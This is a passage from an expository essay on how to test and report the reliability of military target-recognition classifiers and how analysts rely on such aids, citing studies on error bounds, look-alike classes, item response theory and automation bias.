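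Thirty trials without an error give an upper bound of about 10% on the error rate, and 3,000 give 0.1%. A single error in 300 trials raises the bound from 1% to 1.6%, and it takes about 470 trials with only one error to bring it back to 1%. A classifier needs a true error rate well below 1% to complete 300 trials reliably without an error. With a true error rate of 0.5%, it would make at least one error in 78% of such tests.

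Any classifier can be expected to make errors on close look-alikes. At a d′ of 2, even the best possible classifier would make about 48 errors in 300 trials, and from that result a tester could only estimate its true error rate as between roughly 12% and 21%.

These calculations assume that the trials are independent. Suppose the 300 trials are video frames, thirty of each of ten tanks, and the classifier gets either all or none of a tank's frames right. The test then has only ten independent trials, and if the classifier makes no errors, the upper bound on its error rate is 26%.

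The number of possible confusions grows faster than the number of classes. With k classes there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs, or 45 for ten classes and 780 for forty. An ordinary test doesn't need separate pictures for every pair, because with ten classes one picture of a T-62 tests it against all nine others. But each pair has its own worst view. The two tanks are hardest to tell apart when something hides their wheels, and the Peugeot and Fiat vans when the camera sees them from behind. Testing every pair 300 times in its worst view would take 13,500 pictures for ten classes and 234,000 for forty.

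Most of those pictures would be of pairs like tank and bus, which look little alike. In the experiment with simulated radar pictures, confusion between the T-62 and T-72, one pair out of 45, produced about a third of all errors. A tester who could identify the 20 most similar pairs among forty classes would need 6,000 pictures to test them. To identify those pairs before the test and avoid circular reasoning, the tester needs a measure of difficulty that doesn't come from the classifier's own errors.

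### Similarity and distortion

Engineers predicted recognition errors from similarity well before neural networks became the field's dominant method. Boshra and Bhanu (1998), in *Performance modeling of feature-based classification in SAR imagery*, studied a radar program that stored each vehicle, as seen from each direction, as a pattern of bright points. The program compared these patterns with the points in a new image and counted each match as a vote for the corresponding vehicle.

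*Predicting performance of object recognition* (Boshra and Bhanu, 2000) describes a two-stage method for predicting the performance of programs that vote in this way. The first stage calculates how similar each pair of stored objects is at different relative positions. The second combines those similarities with statistical models of uncertainty about where the points in a picture are, occlusion (hidden points) and clutter (stray points from the surroundings). Earlier methods had considered only some of these factors.

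Suppose a program identifies vehicles by giving each candidate one vote for every bright point in the picture that matches it. Vehicle A has 20 bright points, and 15 of them coincide with points on vehicle B, so a clear picture of A gives 20 votes for A and 15 for B. If a wall hides ten of A's points at random, the votes tie only when it hides all five of A's distinctive points, which happens 1.6% of the time. If the vehicles share 18 points instead, the votes tie 24% of the time. The program would get both pairs right in clear pictures, so a test on clear pictures would not reveal this difference.

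A later version of the method calculated upper and lower bounds on accuracy, which were checked against MSTAR radar images. The method needs an explicit list of features, which a neural network doesn't provide. For a neural network, a tester can instead measure how far apart two classes lie in the features of another network. That network may rely on different features from the one under test, so the distance only estimates how much the classes overlap for the network under test.

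### What people find hard

Human viewers can provide a measure of how hard a picture is to recognise that doesn't depend on any network. In *How hard are computer vision datasets?*, Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2023) flashed pictures of household objects on a screen for between 17 milliseconds and 10 seconds, followed by a pattern that stopped further visual processing. Viewers then chose the object's name from a list of 50. A picture's minimum viewing time is the shortest exposure at which at least half the viewers recognised the object. Mayo and colleagues collected 200,382 answers on 4,771 pictures from the ImageNet and ObjectNet collections.

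Just under 90% of the usual benchmark score came from pictures that were easy for people. Most models did markedly worse on pictures that needed longer viewing, while people in the laboratory were still almost perfect when given ten seconds. Measuring viewing times for a new collection costs a few hundred dollars, according to Mayo and colleagues, so a tester can afford to check for missing hard cases before a system goes into use.

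However, viewing time did not capture whatever makes ObjectNet much harder than ImageNet for models, since the two datasets had almost the same spread of viewing times. The experiment also used 50 classes chosen to be dissimilar, so it measured how hard it is to recognise a chair in a poor picture, not how hard it is to tell two kinds of chair apart.

Disagreement between people does show which classes look alike. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (Singh and Pakrashi, 2026) compared human votes with eight networks' answers on CIFAR-10 pictures and photographs of facial expressions. When people disagreed about CIFAR-10 pictures, their second choices tended to fall on similar classes, such as cat and dog or deer and horse. A tester could use such votes to choose which pairs of classes to examine.

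Disagreement among people was much worse at predicting errors on single pictures. People were divided on 5,044 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures where all eight networks agreed, and most of the networks were wrong on only 8 of these. About 50 people voted on each picture, so one careless click was enough to make them "divided". For the facial expressions, when people were divided but the networks agreed, most networks were wrong on 103 of 1,195 pictures (9%). When the networks disagreed too, most were wrong on 497 of 1,376 (36%). Singh and Pakrashi worry that unanimous networks hide real ambiguity, which is a fair concern when the label is a matter of opinion. But disagreement among networks seems to be more useful for predicting errors.

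### What other models get wrong

Networks tend to fail on the same pictures. *Trivial or impossible* (2021) compared 13 variants of one network design on ImageNet. All 13 classified the same 48.2% of the pictures correctly and the same 14.3% incorrectly, and they differed on the remaining 37.5%. If their errors had been independent, hardly any picture would have been misclassified by all 13.

*Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC* (2020) used this overlap to sort pictures in fine-grained collections by how many of five networks classified each one correctly. Pictures that every network misclassifies may just have wrong labels, so someone should look at them before calling them hard. The networks' wrong answers also show which pairs of classes to test.

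The errors of other models can be a far better guide than a model's own forecast. Kim and Moon (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, gave 33 models 12,855 questions about pictures, of kinds such as counting, reading text and judging depth. Before the questions, each model predicted its accuracy on each kind. Among the openly available models, these predictions identified the harder of two kinds 52% of the time, about as often as a coin would. The average accuracy of the other models identified it 94% of the time. (Both figures give more weight to pairs with a large gap in accuracy.)

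The same was true of damaged pictures. For nearly every model, the other models' average loss from blur, low resolution or occlusion was closer to the model's actual loss than its own prediction was.

This method works because most difficulty is shared across models, so it fails for an unusual model. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, for example, stayed far more accurate than the other models at counting large numbers of objects. To find such differences, Kim and Moon had each model answer five unlabelled questions of each kind and recorded the probability it assigned to its own answers. These probabilities correlated weakly with the model's particular strengths and weaknesses (0.26 after allowing for shared difficulty), so they can suggest where to test further but can't replace testing.

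### Item response theory

Examiners have a formula for combining the difficulty of a question with the ability of the person answering. In item response theory, the probability of a right answer is

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is ability, b is the difficulty of the item, a is how sharply the item separates able from less able candidates, and c is the chance of guessing right. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) applies the formula to AI systems, and *On Evaluation of Vision Datasets and Models using Human Competency Frameworks* (2024) to image classifiers, with pictures as the items.

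Ability and difficulty share one scale, and without guessing, a classifier has a 50% chance on a picture whose difficulty equals its ability. Take two classifiers and two pictures, with a = 2 and c = 0:

| | Easy picture (b = −1) | Hard picture (b = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Strong classifier (θ = 1) | 98% | 50% |
| Weak classifier (θ = 0) | 88% | 12% |

The classifiers differ by 10 points on the easy picture and by 38 on the hard one, so a test of only easy pictures would make them look nearly equal. If there are only two possible answers, c is 0.5, and the chances on the hard picture become 75% and 56%.

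Researchers estimate each classifier's ability and each picture's difficulty by running many classifiers on many pictures. They start with rough estimates of ability, find the difficulties that best fit the results, use those to improve the ability estimates, and repeat until the values settle. A tester can then run a new classifier on a small sample of these pictures, estimate its ability θ, and predict how it will do on the others.

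The formula can't give the difficulty of a picture that no classifier has been tested on, and this includes every field picture. A single ability score is also too crude to describe a classifier that is good at trucks and poor at tanks. *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions* (2026) addresses both problems for language models by estimating several abilities per model and predicting results on new questions. *Beyond Scores* (2026) does the same for 41 models and three collections of mathematics questions. It gives every new question the same neutral difficulty, so the only information it uses about a question is the list of abilities required. Its predictions still clearly beat the simple baselines, including on collections not used to estimate the abilities.

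### Rating what a task demands

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents ADeLe, a method that can rate a question even if nobody has tried it. A language model follows written guides to rate the question from 0 to 5 or more on 18 scales, which cover demands such as logical reasoning and knowledge of social science. A further rating covers how easily one could guess the answer. The researchers rated 16,108 text questions from 63 tasks and ran 15 language models on them. For each model, they then trained a small program to predict from the ratings alone whether the model would be right.

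| Questions to predict | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 1 point |
| Questions from new tasks | 0.81 | 2 points |
| Questions from new benchmarks | 0.75 | 4 points |

Predicting a model's average accuracy for every question would score 0.5 on the first measure. The ratings therefore contain a lot of information about single cases, though less as the questions become less familiar. On new benchmarks, the drop was largest for models that reason step by step. Zhou and colleagues suggest that their collection had too few questions hard enough for the best models and missed some combinations of demands.

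Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the work, reports about 88% accuracy in predicting how GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B perform on new tasks. That figure is close to the AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.87 that the 2025 paper reports for these models on familiar tasks, compared with 0.85 and 0.84 on new tasks. An AUROC of 0.88 doesn't mean that 88% of the predictions are correct.

These experiments used text, and most of the models are now old, so their figures don't apply to target recognition, though the idea could. A tester might rate each picture by the number of pixels across the vehicle, how much of the vehicle is hidden, how far the viewing angle is from the nearest one in the training data, and the distance to the most similar class, then check how well the ratings predict errors.

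Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, illustrate the appeal of capability profiles with a high jumper. An athlete who clears two metres and nothing higher is easy to predict, but a record of clearing 85% of all attempts is little help without the height of the bar. They argue that a weaker system with systematic failures can be easier to use than a more accurate one that fails unpredictably. For example, if a classifier confuses two similar tanks only in head-on views, an operator can send those views to an analyst. They still recommend a pilot before full use, because a system in use will probably meet combinations of demands that no test included.

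### Seventeen thousand aircraft encounters

Testers can get almost any score they want by choosing what to count, even with a fixed program and thousands of trials. *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, examined Conflict Probe, which warns air traffic controllers of conflicts between aircraft up to 20 minutes ahead. Two aircraft were in conflict if they were less than 5 nautical miles apart horizontally and less than 1,000 feet apart vertically at the same time.

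Real traffic contains few conflicts because controllers prevent them. To produce the data used in the report, engineers therefore shifted the times of recorded flights around Washington until enough paths crossed. They counted every pair of aircraft that came within 25 nautical miles and 4,000 feet of each other, about 17,000 encounters. The best version of the program was right 96.4% of the time.

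Most of those right answers were silences about aircraft that were never close to a conflict. A controller would hardly worry about two aircraft 24 miles apart, so Rein and colleagues also calculated a score that gave no credit for correct silences:

hits / (hits + misses + false alarms)

The best result was now 19.2%. For Chicago, the two scores were 94.8% and 24.4%.

The published rates imply roughly 150 hits, 15 misses, 600 false alarms and 16,200 correct silences for Washington. (This is approximate, since the best values may come from different versions of the program.) With those numbers, one can see what happens if the testers keep only the closest harmless passes, assuming that all the false alarms are among them:

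| Correct silences counted | Accuracy | False-alarm rate | Hit rate | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,200 | 96% | 4% | 91% | 20% |
| 1,200 | 69% | 33% | 91% | 20% |
| None | 20% | 100% | 91% | 20% |

The hit rate and the share of correct alarms stay the same because neither includes correct silences. But both depend on other choices. For instance, the share of correct alarms depends on how many conflicts the engineers created by shifting flights.

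Whether Conflict Probe passed depended on which encounters were in the test. From 12 earlier experiments, Rein and colleagues estimated that an aid has to be right about 65% of the time before it improves people's performance, with a margin of error from 39% to 72%. Conflict Probe was well above that range on one score and well below it on the other. The report concludes that people who know the work must help choose the encounters, and that an answer should count toward the score only to the extent that it gives a controller useful information. Similarly, pictures of buses inflate a tank classifier's score if people don't need help recognizing buses.

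### What a reliability statement should contain

A statement that meets these objections is longer than "95% accurate", but it still fits in a small table. The figures here are invented:

| Part of the statement | Example |
|---|---|
| Task | Tell T-72s from T-62s, with no other vehicles present |
| Test cases | 300 T-72s, each from a separate encounter, none used in training |
| Conditions | Daylight, no snow, at least 40 pixels across the vehicle |
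| What counts as an error | A wrong name; the classifier may not decline |
| Result for side views | 1 of 150 wrong; true rate below 3.1% with 95% confidence |
| Result for head-on views | 30 of 150 wrong; true rate below 26% with 95% confidence |
| Not tested | Snow, panels over the wheels, decoys, other vehicles |

The overall error rate, 10.3%, is not the error rate for either kind of view. A full statement would include the same figures for T-62s, because a classifier that always answered "T-72" would make no errors on the pictures above. It should also describe how the testers chose the cases and, if they chose them for difficulty, how they measured it.

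Anyone reporting test results should also specify what they tested. The table describes a classifier working alone. Sarah Shoker and Jessica Dorsey argue in Opinio Juris that tests for military targeting should cover the whole system, including its data, its operators, the chain of command and the pace of decisions. A classifier that does acceptably in a static test may perform very differently when its operators have seconds to check each of thousands of answers.

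## When people rely on a classifier in hard cases

Often a person makes the final decision with a classifier's help. An image analyst, for example, may look at a picture, read the software's answer and then choose a label. Analysts need far more help telling a T-62 from a T-72 seen head-on than telling a tank from a bus, but the software also tends to make its errors on such similar pairs. How well the analyst and the software perform together depends on whether they make errors on the same pictures and whether the analyst knows when to follow the software.

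### When both are wrong

Suppose an analyst and a classifier each mislabel 20% of a set of pictures, all of them T-62s or T-72s. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the pictures. Now suppose all their errors fall in the hardest quarter, where each is independently wrong 80% of the time. Each still mislabels 20% overall, but both are wrong on 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 16% of the pictures.

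With two classes, an error rate of 80% is worse than guessing, so those pictures must be misleading. For example, panels might make T-72s look like T-62s. In a milder case, the hardest 40% of pictures are merely unclear, and both the analyst and the classifier guess.

| Where the errors fall | Both wrong | They disagree | Share of agreed answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly over all pictures | 4% | 32% | 6% |
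| In the hardest 40%, where both guess | 10% | 20% | 13% |
| In the hardest 25%, where each is wrong 80% of the time | 16% | 8% | 17% |

The analyst is right on four fifths of the pictures that the classifier gets wrong if their errors are independent, but on only one fifth if all the errors fall in the hardest quarter of the pictures. Agreement is also misleading in that quarter, where the two agree on 68% of the pictures and are wrong on 94% of those.

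Real cases probably lie between these extremes. In the video test described earlier, the correlation between difficulty for people and difficulty for a model was 0.38. It is probably higher for look-alike classes in poor-quality pictures, since neither a person nor a machine can use a detail that the picture doesn't contain.

### Turning the aid on

Trust is an attitude towards an automated aid, while reliance is acting on its output. People can rely on an aid too much, which psychologists call automation bias, or too little, which they call algorithm aversion. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give a military example of relying too little. They write that in 1988 the combat system of the USS Vincennes correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and shot the aircraft down.

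If people relied on aids sensibly, they would use them more in cases where the aid improves their chances more. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) tested whether people use an aid more when the task is harder. In one experiment, 50 people each steered a ship on a screen among 5, 10, 15 or 20 others. One of these was hostile, and it either hunted the participant's ship or shadowed it by copying its moves. Participants had to identify the hostile ship and its behaviour. An aid could highlight suspicious ships, and in the last part participants chose on each trial whether to turn it on.

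The aid raised accuracy from 26% to 43%. But participants turned it on in 52% of the trials with five ships and only 63% of the much harder trials with twenty. The differences in use across all four numbers of ships could have been due to chance. People who did badly without the aid were no more likely to use it than people who did well.

In another experiment with the same task, 86 people faced a wider range of difficulty, and their use of the aid varied more:

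| Ships | Accuracy | Difficulty rating (1 to 5) | Aid turned on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 74% | 2.4 | 45% |
| 15 | 56% | 4.1 | 78% |
| 28 | 49% | 4.3 | 83% |

People turn to an aid when a task becomes much harder, but their confidence in their own ability also matters. Patton found a correlation of only 0.12 between trust in the aid and its use. The correlation between trust minus self-confidence and use was 0.32, which still explains only about a tenth of the variation. In a different task, set in a simulated warehouse, extra work lowered people's performance but not their self-confidence, and they used the aid no more than before.

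The ship aid was less reliable when there were more ships. At the end of a trial in the first ship experiment, it was highlighting the hostile ship 89% of the time with five ships and 62% of the time with twenty, sometimes along with innocent ones. People used the aid slightly more often when it was less reliable. This was still sensible, because their own accuracy also fell, from 46% to 24%, and the aid's benefit did not shrink detectably. Since more ships made the task harder for both people and the aid, the experiment cannot show whether people noticed that the aid had become less reliable.

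### Good and bad advice on hard shapes

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, controlled the aid's accuracy more closely. They asked 36 students to sort four shapes into circles and ellipses. The two shapes in the middle of the range were hard to sort, and the other two were easy. In separate sessions, the students worked without an aid, with an aid that was right 82% of the time, or with one that was right 50% of the time and so gave no information.

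The better aid raised accuracy on the hard shapes by about one percentage point compared with no aid, a difference that could be due to chance. It didn't help on the easy ones. Across both aids, accuracy on hard shapes was 8 points lower when the advice was wrong than when it was right, compared with 4 points lower on easy shapes. In a second experiment, with 36 other students and the three conditions mixed at random, the better aid clearly improved accuracy on hard shapes and again made no difference on easy ones.

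These figures may understate how much people over-relied on the aid. In the first experiment, Zhang and colleagues excluded four students who were wrong more than half the time when the better aid gave bad advice on a hard shape. They took this as a sign that the students were not engaging with the task. But someone who simply followed the aid would also be wrong in those cases, and a commander would most want to know about that behaviour.

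The aids seem to have been equally accurate on easy and hard shapes, which separates the effect of difficulty from the effect of a less accurate aid. But a real classifier that is right 82% of the time overall might be right on 95% of easy cases and 69% of hard ones. The experiment did not test whether people who have learned to trust such an aid on easy cases would notice that it is less accurate on hard ones.

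Soldiers also seem to gain more from an aid under difficult conditions. In *Target Detection and Identification Performance Using an Automatic Target Detection System* (Reiner, Hollands and Jamieson, 2017), 28 soldiers looked for human targets in a virtual environment by day and by night. Software that marked targets improved detection, especially at night. The soldiers were also better at telling friend from foe when the software had marked the target. The benefit at night could be smaller in the field, because a real camera often loses accuracy in the dark and a simulated aid doesn't have to.

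### Errors on easy cases

A visible mistake can reduce people's trust in an aid more than a hidden one. Zhang and colleagues cite research from 2006 in which people looked for targets with the help of an aid. In one experiment, the aid missed targets either on easy trials or on difficult ones. In another, it erred either on difficult trials alone or on both easy and difficult ones, and its errors were misses for some people and false alarms for others.

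When the aid had erred on easy trials, people trusted it less and disagreed with it more often on the difficult trials, which made their overall performance worse. Misses and false alarms had similar effects.

The loss of trust is understandable, because an easy mistake by a person is good evidence of low ability. A human colleague who cannot recognise a tank in a clear side view is unlikely to recognise one behind a hedge. The inference is weaker for a machine, because cases that people find easy can be hard for it. The network that labelled a side-on aeroplane a ship classified about 90% of its pictures correctly, including many that people found harder than the aeroplane.

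An aid that makes errors only on hard cases is also risky. Its users often cannot tell when it is wrong, so they may go on trusting it.

### Worse than the aid alone

The people whom Bartlett and McCarley tested with blue and orange pixels fell far short of the ideal way to combine their judgements with an aid's. The aid had a d′ of 3, which means it was right 93% of the time, and the instructions gave that figure. A typical participant working alone had a d′ of about 2. Ideal weighting would raise this to √(2² + 3²) = 3.6. The results from 108 people in three experiments, converted to accuracy, were roughly:

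| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The person alone | 84% |
| The person with the aid | 90% |
| The aid alone | 93% |
| An ideal combination of both | 96% |

The aid helped, but people would have done even better by ignoring the pictures and copying its answers. Their d′ with the aid was 1.0 below the ideal, and 0.29 below what each pair would have reached by always using the better of the two, person or aid.

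The main reason seems to be that participants overrode the aid on too little evidence. When the aid classifies an image as orange, the odds that the image is orange are about 13 to 1 before the person looks at it, so only strong evidence of blue should outweigh the aid's answer. Participants did require more evidence to contradict the aid than to agree with it, but they shifted their threshold only about half as far as they should have.

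In two of the experiments, the aid also gave the strength of its evidence, such as "Orange 2.14", and participants knew that a higher number meant the aid was more likely to be right. This had no detectable benefit. Awarding points for right answers didn't help either. This is discouraging for confidence scores, because even scores that rank the hard cases well don't help if people ignore them. But a number like 2.14 is hard to interpret, and a percentage might work better.

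All the images were equally difficult on average, and the computer drew the aid's evidence at random, independently of the particular image. This made the person's own judgement as useful as it could be, and it would have added less if the person and the aid had tended to err on the same images. With a correlation of 0.5 between their evidence within each class, ideal use of both would give about 94% accuracy. With a correlation of two thirds, accuracy would be 93%, and the person would add nothing to the aid.

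### The 70% rule

A common rule is that an aid does more harm than good if it is right less than about 70% of the time. Zhang and colleagues put the threshold at 70–75% and attribute it to a 2007 review by Wickens and Dixon. That range is close to Rein and colleagues' rough estimate of 65%.

There is little reason to expect one threshold for every task. Suppose an aid is right 70% of the time on both easy and hard pictures, and its errors are independent of the user's. Its effect depends on how accurate the users are alone and on what they do when they disagree with it:

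| Accuracy of the person alone | Picks at random when they disagree | Always follows the aid | Ideal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% (easy pictures) | 82.5% | 70% | 96% |
| 60% (hard pictures) | 65% | 70% | 72% |

Using the same aid badly can lower a person's score by up to 25 points on easy pictures, but it still helps on hard ones. An ideal user gains something from any aid that does better than guessing, so a threshold found in experiments depends on how people use aids as well as on the aids themselves.

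Monfort (2017), in *Performance, trust, and workload in an automation-aided visual search task*, objects that the 70% threshold is an average over very different studies. The threshold varied with how far away the targets were, whether the aid missed targets or raised false alarms, whether people had to find a vehicle or name its type, and which measure of performance Monfort used.

In *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks*, Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues (2018) asked 140 students and online workers to click on every tank in pictures of grassland. Software placed tank symbols in the pictures, with a reliability between 25% and 100%. Its errors were unmarked tanks for half of the participants and tank symbols on houses for the rest.

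Missing symbols never made people miss more tanks than they did without an aid, even at 25% reliability. False symbols did, even when the aid was quite reliable, and the effect was worse for distant tanks. People who saw false symbols also clicked on more houses, especially distant ones. Both groups trusted their aids about equally, so they seem not to have noticed how differently the two kinds of error affected them.

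In this experiment, people needed a more reliable aid in harder cases, whereas in the table above a mediocre aid was most useful in hard cases. The likely reason is that a false symbol can cause an error that the person would not have made alone. Few people would click on a distant house without a symbol above it. When there is a symbol, they have to decide whether the small shape below it is a tank, which they can hardly check at that distance.

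A difference in the number of real tanks weakens the comparison between the two kinds of error. At 25% reliability, people with missing symbols searched for 36 tanks, while those with false symbols searched for 9 tanks among 27 marked houses. Monfort and colleagues found that people spent less time on each picture as false symbols became more common, and suggest that participants gave up. Participants may also have finished sooner because they had fewer tanks to click on.

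The software's errors were on randomly placed objects, so on average it was as reliable for distant tanks as for near ones. A real recogniser would probably do worse at a distance. The experiment therefore shows how distance affects people when their aid stays equally reliable, but not when the aid gets worse too.

### Telling people how reliable an aid is

Telling users how accurate a classifier is would be an obvious remedy for misplaced trust. Setter, Marciano and colleagues tested this in *The effects of the reliability of an automatic target recognition system* with 12 Israeli Air Force analysts who specialise in radar images. The analysts searched scenes that were built from MSTAR vehicles and contained 10 to 18 objects each. Red rectangles marked the objects that a simulated recogniser had classified as targets. Before each set of images, the researchers told the analysts what share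 of the marked objects were real targets. The analysts also searched unmarked mirror images of the same scenes.

| Share of marks that were right | Hit rate, without marks → with marks | False-alarm rate, without marks → with marks |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 58% → 71% | 18% → 27% |
| 50% | 69% → 69% | 24% → 23% |
| 33% | 66% → 52% | 26% → 21% |

The analysts called more objects targets when the marks were reliable, whether or not they were targets, and fewer when the marks were unreliable. The aid's effect on d′ did not differ significantly between the three levels, so the analysts seem to have changed their threshold for calling something a target without getting better at telling targets from other objects. With only twelve analysts, though, the experiment could easily have missed a modest improvement.

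An analyst who uses an 80% aid well should discriminate better, by accepting marked objects more readily and demanding more evidence for unmarked ones. Lowering the threshold for every object only trades misses for false alarms. Setter and colleagues suggest that the software should give a separate confidence score for each object, so that analysts would be more lenient with the objects most likely to be targets. That would work if the scores were good and analysts used them, but the participants in the pixel experiments did not use the scores.

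Kahn and colleagues asked 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point to classify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. Each cadet saw five easier cases and then five harder ones, with seven or ten seconds for each and some of the features hidden. After the cadet's first answer, an AI system or a human analyst usually offered advice, and the cadet could change the answer. The instructions described the adviser's reliability in words, as either extensively tested for these conditions or still in testing.

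Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, and whether the adviser was a person or a machine made little difference. Overall, they changed 14% of their answers. In 2022, 702 members of the public of similar age and education did the same task and changed 23% of theirs, and the description of the adviser made no significant difference. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated, possibly because of their training.

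Differences in skill could explain part of this. In practice rounds, the cadets were right 77% of the time and the public 52%, which is hardly better than guessing between two answers. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The cadets responded sensibly to what the researchers told them about the advisers, but the advisers described as well tested were apparently no more accurate than the others. The experiment chose at random whether each piece of advice was right, and half of the kinds of advice were wrong under both descriptions.

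The way a classifier's reliability is described also affects how well people use it. Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, had 60 students keep a group of simulated drones level while checking the drones' pictures for threats, with help from a detector that sometimes erred. One group knew the detector's overall accuracy. A second knew how likely an alarm or a silence was to be correct, and a third knew how often the detector sounded an alarm when there was a threat and how often it stayed silent when there was none. The third group relied on the detector less appropriately and scored lower.

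Du and colleagues explain that the hit rate is harder to use because operators also have to account for how common threats are. When targets are rare, as in the example of 50 hostile vehicles among 1,000, most alarms can be false.

People may also doubt the reliability figure they receive. Zhang and colleagues describe a warehouse experiment in which an aid was always 75% reliable, but the instructions gave its reliability as 60%, 75% or 90%. After using the aid, people who had read 60% underestimated its reliability, and so did those who had read the correct figure of 75%, probably because people remember an aid's mistakes better than its successes. Those who had read 90% came closest to the truth.

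In all these experiments, people received figures or descriptions that covered easy and hard cases together. An analyst who knows that 80% of marks are right still doesn't know whether that rate holds for half-hidden tanks.

### Judging what a machine finds hard

Without separate figures, operators have to judge for themselves which cases the classifier is likely to get wrong, and most will probably go by what they find hard. In the video test, the correlation between difficulty for people and difficulty for the model was 0.38. If both kinds of difficulty followed bell-shaped curves, a person who knew exactly how hard two clips were for people would pick the one that was harder for the model about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

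*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) compared several families of models on questions of varying difficulty. The models generally did better on questions that people found easy. But there was no range of easy questions in which the models made no errors, or in which people checking the answers reliably noticed them. Newer models probably fail on fewer easy questions. That makes the remaining failures harder to anticipate, because a user who has seen hundreds of right answers to easy questions has little reason to check the next one.

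People can do better if they know where a particular machine fails. The 2006 research on easy errors led to the recommendation that operators be told an aid's specific limits, so that they can compare its accuracy with their own. A warning that the machine "often confuses T-62s and T-72s seen from the front" would be more useful to an analyst than "88% accurate". Such a warning has to come from tests of the machine, since neither the analyst's intuition nor the machine's own forecast is a good substitute.

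### Passing hard cases to people

Selective classification offers a simpler division of labour, but its value depends on how well the person does on exactly the cases that the machine passes on. Take the classifier whose errors all fall in the hardest quarter, and suppose it passes that whole quarter to an analyst:

| Analyst's error rate on the cases passed on | Overall error rate |
|---|---|
| 80% | 20% |
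| 50% | 12.5% |
| 20% | 5% |

Passing a classifier's hard cases to an analyst achieves nothing if the analyst gets them wrong as often as the classifier would. An analyst's average accuracy across all pictures is therefore a poor guide to the benefit. A trial would have to measure how well analysts do on the pictures that are passed to them.

When the features of two classes overlap, a person needs new information to do better than the classifier. In the drone example with a d′ of 2, the software's best guesses about the vehicles it declined to classify would have been right 73% of the time. Even a very experienced analyst could not beat that with only the vehicle's length, but one who could also see the whole image, request another view or learn where the vehicle came from might do much better.

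People need time to use that information. If a system handles 1,000 pictures an hour and passes a quarter of them to a single analyst, the analyst has about 14 seconds for each. If it passes on 52%, as the drone software did, the analyst has about 7 seconds. Similar targets therefore give people more cases to review, and harder ones, and a deadline may push them back towards accepting the system's label.

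It is also unclear whether the analyst should see that guess. Seeing it could help if the machine is still more accurate than the analyst, but wrong advice did the most damage on hard shapes. Showing the picture before the advice may not prevent this, since Bartlett and McCarley cite evidence that people rely on an aid about equally in either order. Asking analysts to record their own answer before they see the machine's would at least preserve an independent judgement to compare it with. The analyst never sees the errors that the machine makes with high confidence.

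Monfort and colleagues suggest another way to divide the work when software is not reliable enough at long range. The software could mark only near targets, and soldiers could concentrate on distant ones. This would spare soldiers false symbols that they cannot check, but they would have to find distant tanks without help, and participants missed more of those than of the near ones. The symbols might also draw attention away from the rest of the scene, which Setter and colleagues call attentional tunnelling. Soldiers who get used to looking at the symbols could then overlook the unmarked distant tanks.
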